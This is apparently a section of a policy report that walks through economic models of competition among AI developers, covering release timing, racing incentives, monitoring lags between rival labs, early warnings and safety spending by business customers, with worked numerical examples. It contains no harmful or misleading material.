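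The two models differ in when a developer's own carelessness does harm. In the invented model above, a careless firm causes a catastrophe only if it wins, which happens less often when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, the least restricted system can cause a catastrophe whoever wins, so each developer faces the full risk of its own recklessness however many rivals it has. Polborn's assumption seems closer to an industry in which several companies run powerful systems at once. Still, a company that believes it can be first and shut the others out may behave as the invented model predicts.

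### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

A developer also decides when to release a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system in the first period, or test it during that period and then decide whether to release it. Release reveals whether the system is safe, but a firm can withdraw an unsafe system only after it has done some harm. The paper compares firms that compete with firms that coordinate their first-period decisions to maximize joint profit.

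Suppose a safe system can earn $100 million in each period, and an unsafe one costs its owner $400 million in liability. Each system has a 25% chance of being unsafe. Releasing without testing therefore loses $25 million on average in the first period. Tests catch every unsafe system, so if the firms coordinated, both would delay release to test.

A firm that releases first keeps 85% of the market if its rival later releases a safe product, instead of the half it would otherwise have. If the two systems' risks are unrelated, both are safe 56% of the time and the head start is worth $19.7 million on average. This isn't enough to make a firm release early alone. If its rival is also releasing early, they split the early loss at $12.5 million each, which makes releasing worthwhile. Both firms may therefore wait, or both may release early because each fears losing the head start to the other.

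If the systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 75% of the time. The head start is worth $26.3 million, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each earns $25 million instead of the $37.5 million it would earn if both waited, and the chance that someone releases an unsafe system rises from zero to 25%. Similarity makes the race worse because a head start is valuable only when there is a rival with a safe system to keep out.

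Similarity also gives firms a reason to wait, because one firm's release shows the other whether its own system is safe. Suppose the systems are equally similar, but tests catch only 80% of unsafe ones and the first firm to release keeps just 55% of the market. A firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars, is then:

| Firm's choice | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
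| Release early | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| Wait | 33.8 | 19.5 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait and earn $19.5 million each, although they would have earned $25 million each by releasing together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit.

The delay may benefit everyone other than the two firms. The chance of an unsafe release is 25% if both firms release early and 9% if both wait and test. Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early, when an accident would greatly harm outsiders and the two periods matter about equally. Under those conditions, competition improves safety if it leads firms to wait for each other, but reduces it if the value of a head start leads them to release early.

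### Gan's racing hurdle

In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time, which usually lowers the *cumulative hazard*, H, the total danger accumulated over the race. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

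The *racing hurdle* is the amount by which another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. With N labs, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate and π is the share of the labs' total future value that goes to the commercial winner. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ.

With more labs, a month of delay must remove more danger before a lab thinks it worthwhile, for two reasons. First, each lab counts only 1/N of the danger its own speed adds. Second, each lab has N − 1 rivals from whom it can take the prize. Each new lab shrinks the prize as a share of the industry's total value (π), but (N − 1) × π still rises.

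With three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule would move all labs together, so none would gain a better chance at the prize, and it would include all of the danger. The hurdle under that rule is 0.25%, so many delays that a racing lab would reject would meet it.

| Market | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
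|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

These figures apply only if total danger at a given pace does not change when labs join. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls slightly, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

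The common rule in the table nearly stops capability research and delays the end of the race by more than four years, which few governments or companies would accept. If the rule could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, labs would spend 7.7% of their computing power on research and the risk would be 47%. That is still much lower than 75%, and it is a more realistic measure of what a politically acceptable rule might achieve.

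Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 5% of computing power spent on safety, the size of the prize and the discount rate are assumptions. The 50% that the three racing labs spend on research is also an assumption, and Gan set κ at the value that makes labs choose it. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that hard, but it doesn't predict that they will.

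With a full-speed risk of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, compared with a reduction of 69 points before. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or the race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend 50%. The claim that competition speeds labs up is more robust than any of the individual percentages.

### Why audits leave the race in place

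The White House Accord commits its signatories to controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, a lab that signs it gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits might still persuade labs to put more computing power into safety. The model can't estimate how much more, so Gan simply imposes higher amounts:

| Computing power spent on safety | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
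|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs speed up as they become safer, because a month of delay removes less danger. When 25% of their computing power goes to safety, they put all the rest into research and leave none for customers. If audits made safety research more productive without increasing the amount of it, labs would also speed up, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

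In the model, a lab can pass every audit and still go too fast, because the Accord lets each company choose its own speed. This is hardly an argument against audits, since a fall from 75% to 53.6% would be a major achievement for a voluntary agreement. The model also does not cover how well auditors find problems.

A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts the share of its computing power used for research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

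Rivals' responses also depend on how many labs there are. If one of N labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, the other lab always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. UChicago Harris presents a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to more safety. Together, the results suggest that such a commitment works best when a developer has very few rivals.

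### What each model varies

The models disagree about numbers partly because "one more developer" is a different event in each.

| Model | How competition changes | What stays fixed | What a developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms divide the same resources | The industry's total resources | Speed or safety |
| Polborn | More developers compete | How danger depends on the least restricted system | How tightly to restrict its technology |
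| Choi and colleagues | Two firms stop coordinating | Two firms with equal chances of being unsafe | When to release |
| Gan | New labs arrive with their own computing power | Each lab's safety share, and usually total danger at a given pace | How fast to do research |

A start-up that hires a leading lab's engineers fits the first model best. A rich company that builds new data centres is closer to the extra lab in Gan's model, and probably adds danger of its own. Choi and colleagues' model leaves out spending on safety and Gan's holds it constant, so neither can show competition making a developer cut its safety budget. Bueno de Mesquita's model can, but it leaves out whether customers or rivals can observe the cut.

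### Adding careful and careless developers

Developers in these models are never unsure whether a rival is careful. Choi and colleagues assume identical firms, though they acknowledge that real AI companies approach safety differently. In Polborn's model, some developers value winning more than others, but they all know who values it most.

Suppose that, in the invented model, careful developers always put 20% of their resources into speed and careless ones put in 60%. If three careful developers race against two careless ones, a careless one wins two times out of three, because the careless developers are faster. The risk of catastrophe is 47%, compared with 36% if all five were equally likely to win. A race therefore tends to favor careless developers, and a high share of careful developers, μ, gives less protection than it seems to.

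Because of this selection, risk rises with the number of developers even if none of them changes its behaviour. If each developer has a 60% chance of being careful, the risk is 36% with one developer, 41% with two and 44% with five. The effect of an extra developer depends on its type. Adding a sixth developer to the race above would lower the risk from 47% to 44% if it were careful and raise it to 50% if it were careless. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that cautious public entry can improve welfare, even though it adds a competitor.

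As in the two-team race, suspicion alone can make a careful developer less safe. Suppose it faces a single rival, doesn't mind waiting, and has the same payoffs as before. It puts 20% into speed if it knows its rival is careful too, and 32% if it knows its rival is careless and will put 60% into speed. If it can't tell and μ is 0.6, it puts in about 25%.

In the release game, a small change in μ can matter much more. Suppose that tests are perfect, the two systems' risks are unrelated, and careless developers always release early. A careful developer that expects other careful developers to wait should then release early if its rival is careless with a probability above 42.5%. Careful developers can therefore keep waiting if μ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.5.

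One careless developer does the most damage in Polborn's model, where the most reckless developer determines the level of danger. The others match its recklessness, because being more careful would make them lose the contest without making anyone safer. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of being careful (μ = 0.9), the chance that all of them are careful is 81% with two developers but only 35% with ten.

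Hidden diligence also weakens the effect of one lab's restraint, because the lab has to prove its restraint to influence others. The rivals in Gan's calculation slow from 50% to 35% because they know that the first lab has slowed. If they couldn't see this and stayed at 50%, the risk would fall only to about 61%, instead of 57%.

### The case for fewer developers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. If four firms with equal shares of a fixed pool merged into two, the risk in the table near the start of this section would fall from 26.5% to 22.1%, and AGI would take about a year and a half longer. Each merged firm would gain less from a small increase in speed and would bear more of the damage itself.

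A merger can also reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. In the second release example, each of two similar firms tests its system with a 20% chance of missing a fatal problem, and either may then release. If they merged and released only when both tests found no fatal problem, they would earn more by waiting ($71 million) than by releasing early ($50 million). If the tests fail independently, the chance of an unsafe release would fall from 9% to 1%. If the tests had the same blind spots, the merged firm's chance of an unsafe release would be 5%.

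Two firms could pool test results without merging, by agreeing to share them and release only if both tests were clean. But each would depend on the other to test properly, and a careless firm could report a clean result without doing the work. A merger helps because the owner can inspect both laboratories.

In Gan's figures, the risk falls from 75% to 53% when three labs become two, which appears to be stronger evidence, but that comparison removes the third lab's computing power from the race. In a real merger, the new company would keep both labs' chips and could use them to go faster, so the 53% shouldn't count as a forecast of the risk after a merger.

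Going from three developers to two may be harmful, because in Polborn's model two is the worst number if developers fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. A merger ends the contest only if it leaves a single developer, and a national monopoly would still face foreign rivals.

Having very few developers creates its own dangers. Choi and colleagues note that if banks, hospitals and security firms all rely on one or two AI models, a flaw in one model can disrupt many of them at once. A monopolist's customers also can't leave for a more careful supplier, which removes the pressure that kept firms trying in Hörner's model. With μ at 0.6, there is a 40% chance that the one remaining developer is careless. The average risk may be lower than in a crowded race, but there is no other developer to compare the monopolist with or to take over if it fails.

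Other policies target the reward for being first rather than the number of developers. Choi and colleagues favour public support for open models, which anyone can download and run, as this would shrink the advantage of early release. They also favour wider access to computing power for academic researchers, which would encourage different technical approaches and make systems less alike. In Gan's model, labs that immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, publication comes late, leaves out private research and helps foreign competitors, so it would achieve less.

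A common limit on speed would keep several developers in business and remove more of the risk than any merger in these examples. Companies could have a selfish reason to support one, because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, as UChicago Harris notes. Such a limit would raise competition-law questions, although Gan argues that it differs from an agreement on prices or output. Labs would also be tempted to break it, because when all of them obey, they stay level, and a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning.

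## Watching a rival that may never stop

A shared limit on the pace of AI development works only if each lab can find out whether the others are keeping to it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was willing to back a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the more specific worry that China will take the lead if US labs slow down alone.

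In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that this describes AI firms only while the danger is low. Once the danger is high, each firm would stop if its rival did, so the problem becomes one of coordination. In their model, whether firms stop depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped, and on how likely each thinks it is that its rival would ever stop.

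### Two firms that can stop for good

Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from what it has built. It is as if a disaster would occur once either firm reached some unknown level of technology.

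Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops never restarts. They argue that it might first have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure, which could cost so much that it never would. A two-week pause in training, like OpenAI's, would not count as stopping.

### How far the race goes when nothing is hidden

Consider a firm whose rival has frozen at its current level. A little more progress would raise all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but it would also risk losing all of them. The firm should stop once the risk is at least as large as the gain. The stopping threshold, τ^R, is the point at which this happens for two firms that are level:

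rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit ≤ λ.

Here λ is the hazard rate, the risk of disaster per unit of time.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a prize. A firm's own progress enlarges its prize at a rate of 30% per unit of technology. If the firms are level, pulling ahead also enlarges its share at a rate of 50%. The hazard rate starts at 20% and grows by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, with each unit. It reaches 80%, the sum of the two gains, at a technology level of 3.47, and no equilibrium goes beyond that level. If the contest for shares is twice as sharp, the limit rises to 4.68.

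To see why neither firm passes the threshold, suppose A and B have both reached 3.47. If A stops, B sees it at once and stops too, because at this level more progress isn't worth the risk even against a rival that has stopped. A can therefore end the danger by stopping. If A carried on, it would be worse off even in the best case, where B stood still. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, since the last firm still advancing would stop, the one before it knows this, and so on.

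In the single race described earlier, making care visible could backfire if the rival was hostile. Here visibility helps, because the rival also has income to lose and is no longer racing anyone.

However, technology always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never advanced, which is 1.91 in the example. The firms either stop together exactly at the threshold or stop at different times, both before it.

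### When news of a stop arrives late

Each firm now learns that its rival has stopped only after a random detection lag. The news arrives at rate ω (the news rate), so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

During the lag, a firm that stops first loses customers to its rival, which keeps improving, and still faces the danger from the rival's advances. If the lag is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium that is certain to end in disaster.

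Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a race that has already passed the threshold, so that each firm would stop at once if its rival did. The hazard rate λ is constant. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and r is the discount rate. Their example uses r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. They attach no unit to time, but if it is years, a race ends in disaster after one year on average. The values of three outcomes, as multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, are:

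| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| A firm stops and its rival never does | V_S(0) = 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

(The example breaks one condition that the paper states, that r exceeds α − β, but all these values are still finite.)

A firm that stops first starts out as badly off as in the last row. If the news reaches its rival in time, the rival stops and the firm moves up to the first row. Stopping first is therefore worth

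V_S(ω) = V_S(0) + (1/r − V_S(0)) × ω/(ω + r + λ + β).

This equals the value of racing when

ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

If the rival is sure to follow, stopping first therefore pays even when the news takes almost 15 years on average to arrive. The technology is likely to cause a disaster within about a year, so the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping still pays because the firm's future is worth ten years' profit if the news does arrive in time, compared with little more than one year's profit if the firm races.

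If news travels more slowly than this, endless racing is one equilibrium, but there are others in which both firms stop. If it travels faster, racing eventually stops in every equilibrium of the example. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both may hold out for a while. With fast monitoring, the gain from outlasting a rival is about 7.5/ω times yearly profit, while each year of delay costs each firm about 7.5 times yearly profit, so neither will hold out for much longer than the detection lag.

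The formula for the minimum news rate also shows that two effects of competition work in opposite directions. If a firm's own progress becomes more profitable (α rises from 0.5 to 0.6), the longest tolerable average lag falls from 15 years to about 11. If a rival's progress becomes more harmful (β rises from 0.25 to 0.4), it rises to 18 years. Greater harm from a rival makes stopping easier because a firm that keeps racing suffers that harm for as long as the race lasts, while a firm that stops suffers it only until its rival hears the news.

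### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if it heard the right news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm has probability μ (p in their notation) of being *rational*, meaning it has the payoffs above. Otherwise it is *crazy*, meaning it never stops. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

A rational firm can race for ever, which is worth V_R whichever type its rival is, as long as the rival doesn't stop first. It can also stop first and hope to be followed, which is worth

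μ × V_S(ω) + (1 − μ) × V_S(0).

Alternatively, all rational firms could stop on a date they all know. Keeping to that date is worth

μ × 1/r + (1 − μ) × V_S(0).

A firm can also let the date pass, race on, and stop only when it hears that its rival has stopped. Against a rational rival that kept to the date, this is worth

V_W(ω) = (r + ω) / (r × (ω + r + λ − α)).

Against a crazy rival, no news ever comes and the firm gets V_R. Waiting to verify is therefore worth

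μ × V_W(ω) + (1 − μ) × V_R.

Each trust threshold comes from comparing two of these values. Stopping first beats racing if the odds that the rival is rational, μ/(1 − μ), are at least

(V_R − V_S(0)) / (V_S(ω) − V_R).

Stopping together beats waiting to verify if the odds are at least

(V_R − V_S(0)) / (1/r − V_W(ω)).

The top line is the same in both because it shows what a firm loses by stopping when its rival is crazy, which is 0.44 in the example. The bottom lines show what the firm gains by stopping if its rival turns out to be rational. Stopping first leads the rival to stop too, while stopping on time avoids the danger of racing on until the news arrives.

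With a news rate of 0.5, or an average lag of two years, stopping together requires odds of 0.096 and stopping first requires odds of 0.211. Odds of x correspond to a share of x/(1 + x), so the required shares are 8.7% and 17.4%.

If μ is below 8.7%, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. The outcome in that range depends on what firms expect each other to do, so an agreement with a fixed start date could matter even if nobody could enforce it.

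When μ is above 17.4%, two rational firms can't be certain to race forever, because a firm expecting an endless race would do better to stop and have its rival follow. The probability that they race forever is at most (threshold odds / actual odds)², where the threshold odds are the odds at μ = 17.4%. This limit is 24% at μ = 30% and 4.4% at μ = 50%.

### Why faster news can hurt before it helps

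Take odds of 0.09, which means that μ is 8.3%. These are the values of the four choices at different news rates:

| News rate | Average lag (years) | Race for ever | Stop first | Stop together | Wait to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.51 | 1.75 |

With an average lag of four years, a rational firm that expects its rival to stop on the agreed date will stop too. If it waited for proof, it would race on for years against a rival that may already have stopped, and would run a large risk of causing the disaster itself. When the lag falls to two years, waiting becomes the better choice. It protects the firm from stopping while a crazy rival races on, and it now adds less risk of disaster if the rival is rational.

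But the rival makes the same calculation. If both firms wait for proof, neither ever gets it, and both receive the racing payoff of 1.18. The joint stop is no longer an equilibrium once the news rate reaches about 0.43, an average lag of 2.3 years. Stopping first isn't worthwhile until the rate reaches about 1.79, an average lag of under seven months. Between those rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though monitoring is better than when the joint stop was possible.

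When news that a firm has stopped travels faster, stopping first becomes more attractive because the rival hears about it sooner. A joint stop also becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that waits to verify that its rival has stopped finds out sooner and is more tempted to wait. A penalty for stopping late would reduce that temptation, and monitoring could then improve without undermining the agreement.

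At a news rate above 1.79, firms no longer stop together at these odds, because waiting is still better than stopping on the date. Instead, one stops and the other follows when it learns of this. The guarantee is weak just above this threshold. At a rate of 2, the formula gives an upper limit of 90% on the probability that two rational firms race forever, and even instant news lowers that limit only to 30%.

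No amount of monitoring is enough if μ is below 4.7%. A firm that stops when its rival is crazy is worse off than one that races, and finding out sooner doesn't help a firm that has already stopped for good.

### How large the harm from faster news could be

In the paper's example, the harm is very small. At μ = 8.3%, the chance that both firms are rational is 0.7%. In every other case, at least one firm races until disaster, whatever the other does. Losing the joint stop therefore raises the chance of disaster from 99.3% to 100%. The harm also occurs only when μ is between about 7% and 12%. If μ were 60%, as in many of the earlier examples, faster news would make stopping first worthwhile long before it eliminated the joint stop.

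The harm can be much larger with other parameter values. In one example, r is still 0.1, but the hazard rate is 0.2, so a race lasts five years on average, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.1. Racing is then worth 4 times yearly profit, and stopping beside a crazy rival is worth 2.5 times. Because firms have less danger to escape, they need more trust before they will stop, and the harmful range of μ rises to about 43–54%.

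At μ = 50% in this version, two rational firms can stop together if the average monitoring lag is more than 5.5 years. A firm gains from stopping first only if the lag is under 3.75 years. Shortening the lag from six years to four would therefore raise the chance of disaster from 75% to 100%, if firms had been stopping together before. Shortening it to one month would reverse most of that increase, because the chance that two rational firms race forever would then be at most 7%.

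These calculations are a reason to prefer a large improvement in monitoring to a modest one when trust is moderate. They don't make a good case for avoiding monitoring altogether, because without monitoring, a joint stop depends on every rational firm expecting the others to keep to the date.

### How well this fits hidden diligence

The hidden trait in this model is willingness to stop, whereas μ usually stands for careful testing in this report. A developer might test thoroughly and still refuse to stop because it thinks its rivals are worse. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. Another developer might test badly but stop as soon as everyone else did. Rivals therefore can't rely on an audit of a developer's testing to predict whether it will stop.

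The model does fit hidden diligence in one respect. When trust is low, a rational firm races exactly as a crazy one does (a pooling equilibrium), so rivals who watch it race learn nothing about whether it would have stopped. Two firms can therefore destroy each other without either learning that the other would have stopped.

In the model, news that a rival has stopped is always true. In practice, to confirm this, an inspector would have to establish that no large training run was under way in any data centre. A public announcement would prove little, because a developer that meant to carry on in secret could make the same one. Adding false reports to the model would make a firm less willing to act on the news.

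The model also takes the news rate as given, so it can't show whether competition makes firms watch their rivals more or less. Companies in older industries have had to decide whether to pay to inspect one another. A developer whose rival is likely to follow would gain from paying to make its own stop visible. At μ = 8.3%, it might prefer to pay for news about the rival, and using news that way destroys the joint stop.

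Fudenberg and Koh suggest that other changes could overturn parts of the result. If a firm just behind the leader adds almost as much danger as the leader does, then when either one stops, the race becomes safer for the other, which may encourage it to go further. If firms can restart, the argument that no firm passes the threshold fails, because the threat to resume can support longer races. That threat could also support an earlier stop, since each firm would know that breaking the truce would restart the race.

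### Warnings that a rival might not believe

A firm may also want to warn its rivals that the technology has become dangerous. The difficulty is that even a false warning can slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to run a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

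Suspicion weakens a warning, as an invented example shows. Lab B thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Lab A's test sounds an alarm 90% of the time if the models are dangerous and 10% of the time if they aren't. If A always reports honestly, a warning raises B's estimate to 69%. But if B thinks there is a 50% chance that A would send a warning whatever its test found, the same warning raises the estimate only to 30%.

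If B starts the safety project once it puts the probability of danger at 50%, it acts on the warning it trusts and ignores the other. Suppose B can also run a rough test that is right 80% of the time. If that test shows danger too, B's estimate rises from 30% to 63%, and it starts the project. This agrees with the model's result that a warning is most credible when the receiving lab can almost verify the evidence itself. Labs that share results selectively to exaggerate a danger can damage trust in all shared evidence.

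Labs may believe a warning and still not act on it. The model also has a *hysteresis trap*, in which labs demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together. They demand this much because they fear losing their place in the race. If that fear raises B's threshold for acting from 50% to 75%, B ignores even an honest warning from A.

This adds a harm of competition that *Racing to Ruin* leaves out, where firms always know how dangerous the race is. It also suggests that rivals with similar technical skill may cooperate more easily than a leader and a distant follower, because each can check the other's claims. However, many race models predict that closely matched firms will compete hardest.

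A real accident is harder to dismiss as exaggeration than a rival's report. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would do little by itself to slow a race in which the winner takes almost everything. The disaster would help if it led to legal liability for harm or to agreements to share very large profits, because these change what firms gain from racing.

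*Racing to Ruin* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a rise in danger. In its main model, a higher hazard rate makes firms stop earlier and lets them tolerate slower news, because stopping protects income that a disaster would destroy. This result requires that stopping ends the risk. If dangerous technology stays dangerous after development stops, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms should compare the gain from progress with how fast the risk is growing, adjusted for its current level. A uniformly higher risk then prolongs the race, because firms have less future left to protect.

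### Capabilities that rivals see only after release

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Firms can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading technology is ahead of safety research, so firms can grow without danger by *pacing*, which means advancing together at speed g.

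When each firm can see the other's progress immediately and the hazard rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how that rate compares with two cut-offs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by racing. Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing by both firms is not, at least when firms' choices depend only on the current state of the race. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, which makes pacing easier to sustain even though the research also makes racing safer.

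In the version with a lag, a firm's rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, L years after developing it. The agreement relies on the threat of a permanent race. Both firms pace until one sees that the other has broken the agreement, and then both race forever.

Consider an invented case with g = 0.5, α = 0.8, β = 0.6, a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard rate of 0.2. Pacing is worth 5 times current yearly profit, while racing from the start is worth 3.33. If a firm races in secret, its profits grow just fast enough to offset discounting and the risk of disaster. Each year of undetected racing is therefore worth one year's current profit, and breaking the agreement is worth

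L + 3.33.

This exceeds 5 if the lag is longer than about 20 months, so firms can sustain pacing only if they learn of each other's internal progress within that time. The limit would be about 10 months at a hazard rate of 0.15 and four years at 0.3. A higher hazard rate allows a longer lag because a firm that breaks away risks more of its own future.

Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter lag never makes this agreement harder to keep. The firms are already pacing, so neither has to wait for proof that the other has begun. They only need to learn of a breach, and learning of it sooner shortens the time in which a cheat can profit. Tightening monitoring of a slowdown that firms have already begun is therefore probably safer than offering tighter monitoring as a reason to begin one. The comparison is imperfect because firms in this later model never doubt that their rival is rational.

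*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. They could do this only if they were free to publish what they learn about unreleased systems, and Transluce's terms with OpenAI do not allow that.

Even very prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but not certain. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, because a firm may gain nothing by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The tolerable lag may also be shorter in reality than in the model. In the model, an internal system earns nothing until its owner deploys it, but AI companies already use unreleased models to speed up their own research, so a hidden lead could grow faster in reality.

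## Business customers who pay for accidents

A developer's rivals may take months to learn that it has cut its safety work. A company that builds its product on the developer's model may find out sooner, because it loses money when the model misbehaves. Competition among such companies could then raise safety spending, if they compete to have fewer accidents and pay the developer to help. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the rush to release models has pushed the labs themselves to build better testing tools, although the improving test scores it cites can't show that competition was the cause.

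### One provider and several competing firms

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Nikita Tsoy models several firms that build on one provider's AI model. The paper's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages its agency's reputation or gets it fined, but does not directly harm the provider. The agencies can train the chatbot on their own safety data, and the provider can train the underlying model on safety data too.

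Each firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when there is almost no safety data. The firm's own data is k and the provider's is n. The provider's data is less relevant to each firm's work, so n counts only as n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A higher β means accidents fall faster as data accumulates.

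The provider chooses n first. Each firm then bargains with it separately over an access fee, chooses k, and decides how much to sell.

### Why the firms spend more than suits them jointly

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more. Its rivals respond by selling less, which keeps the price up and makes the cost reduction worth more to the first firm. The more alike the products are, the more the rivals cut back. Part of what a firm gains from safety is therefore profit its rivals lose.

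Let γ be the similarity of the products, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and let N be the number of firms. The value of a small cost reduction to the firm that makes it, divided by its value to the whole industry, is

(2 + γ(N − 2)) / (2 − γ).

With four firms and γ = 0.5 this ratio is 2, so half of a firm's gain comes from its rivals.

Suppose β is 1 and a batch of safety data costs $1,000. A firm would lose $400,000 in profit to accidents if it bought one batch and $20,000 if it bought 20. A 21st batch would save about $950, less than its price, so each firm stops at 20. If the four firms agreed on safety spending to maximise their joint profit, they would ignore the gains they make at each other's expense and buy about 14 batches each. Each would earn roughly $1,700 more, and their chatbots would have more accidents.

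In the next table, only the number of firms and the similarity of their products change. The last column adds consumers' gains from lower prices and higher output, but not the harm that accidents do to them.

| Firms | Similarity (γ) | Batches when firms compete | Batches that maximise joint profit | Batches that maximise profit plus consumers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 22.9 | 19.8 | 26.2 |
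| 4 | 0.25 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 19.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 14.7 |

In the model, competing firms always spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, and the gap widens as competition gets closer. But each firm spends less as more firms enter, because a firm with fewer sales saves less by preventing accidents. Each firm's spending also falls at first as their products become more similar, then rises slightly once the products are very alike. The model therefore gives a strong reason to stop competitors from agreeing on how much to spend on safety, but no reason to expect a market with ten firms to be safer than a market with two.

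### Why the provider may spend too little

Safety data that the provider buys helps every firm, so it can save the industry more than it costs. Suppose the provider's model starts out as safe as one batch would make it, and ρ is 0.5. If the provider spends $3,000 to go from one batch to four, its contribution to each firm doubles from one batch to two. Each of the four firms can then buy one batch fewer, which saves them $4,000 in total. But if the provider can bargain for half of any gain, its fees rise by only $2,000, so it doesn't invest.

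The firms would together be willing to pay the provider more, but they bargain separately and only after the provider has spent the money, so nobody arranges the payment. The provider also invests more if it charges a flat subscription instead of a fee for each use. A fee for each use raises the cost of every sale, and in this example a firm loses about $1.14 for every dollar the provider collects. A flat subscription avoids this loss, so the provider keeps more of the gain.

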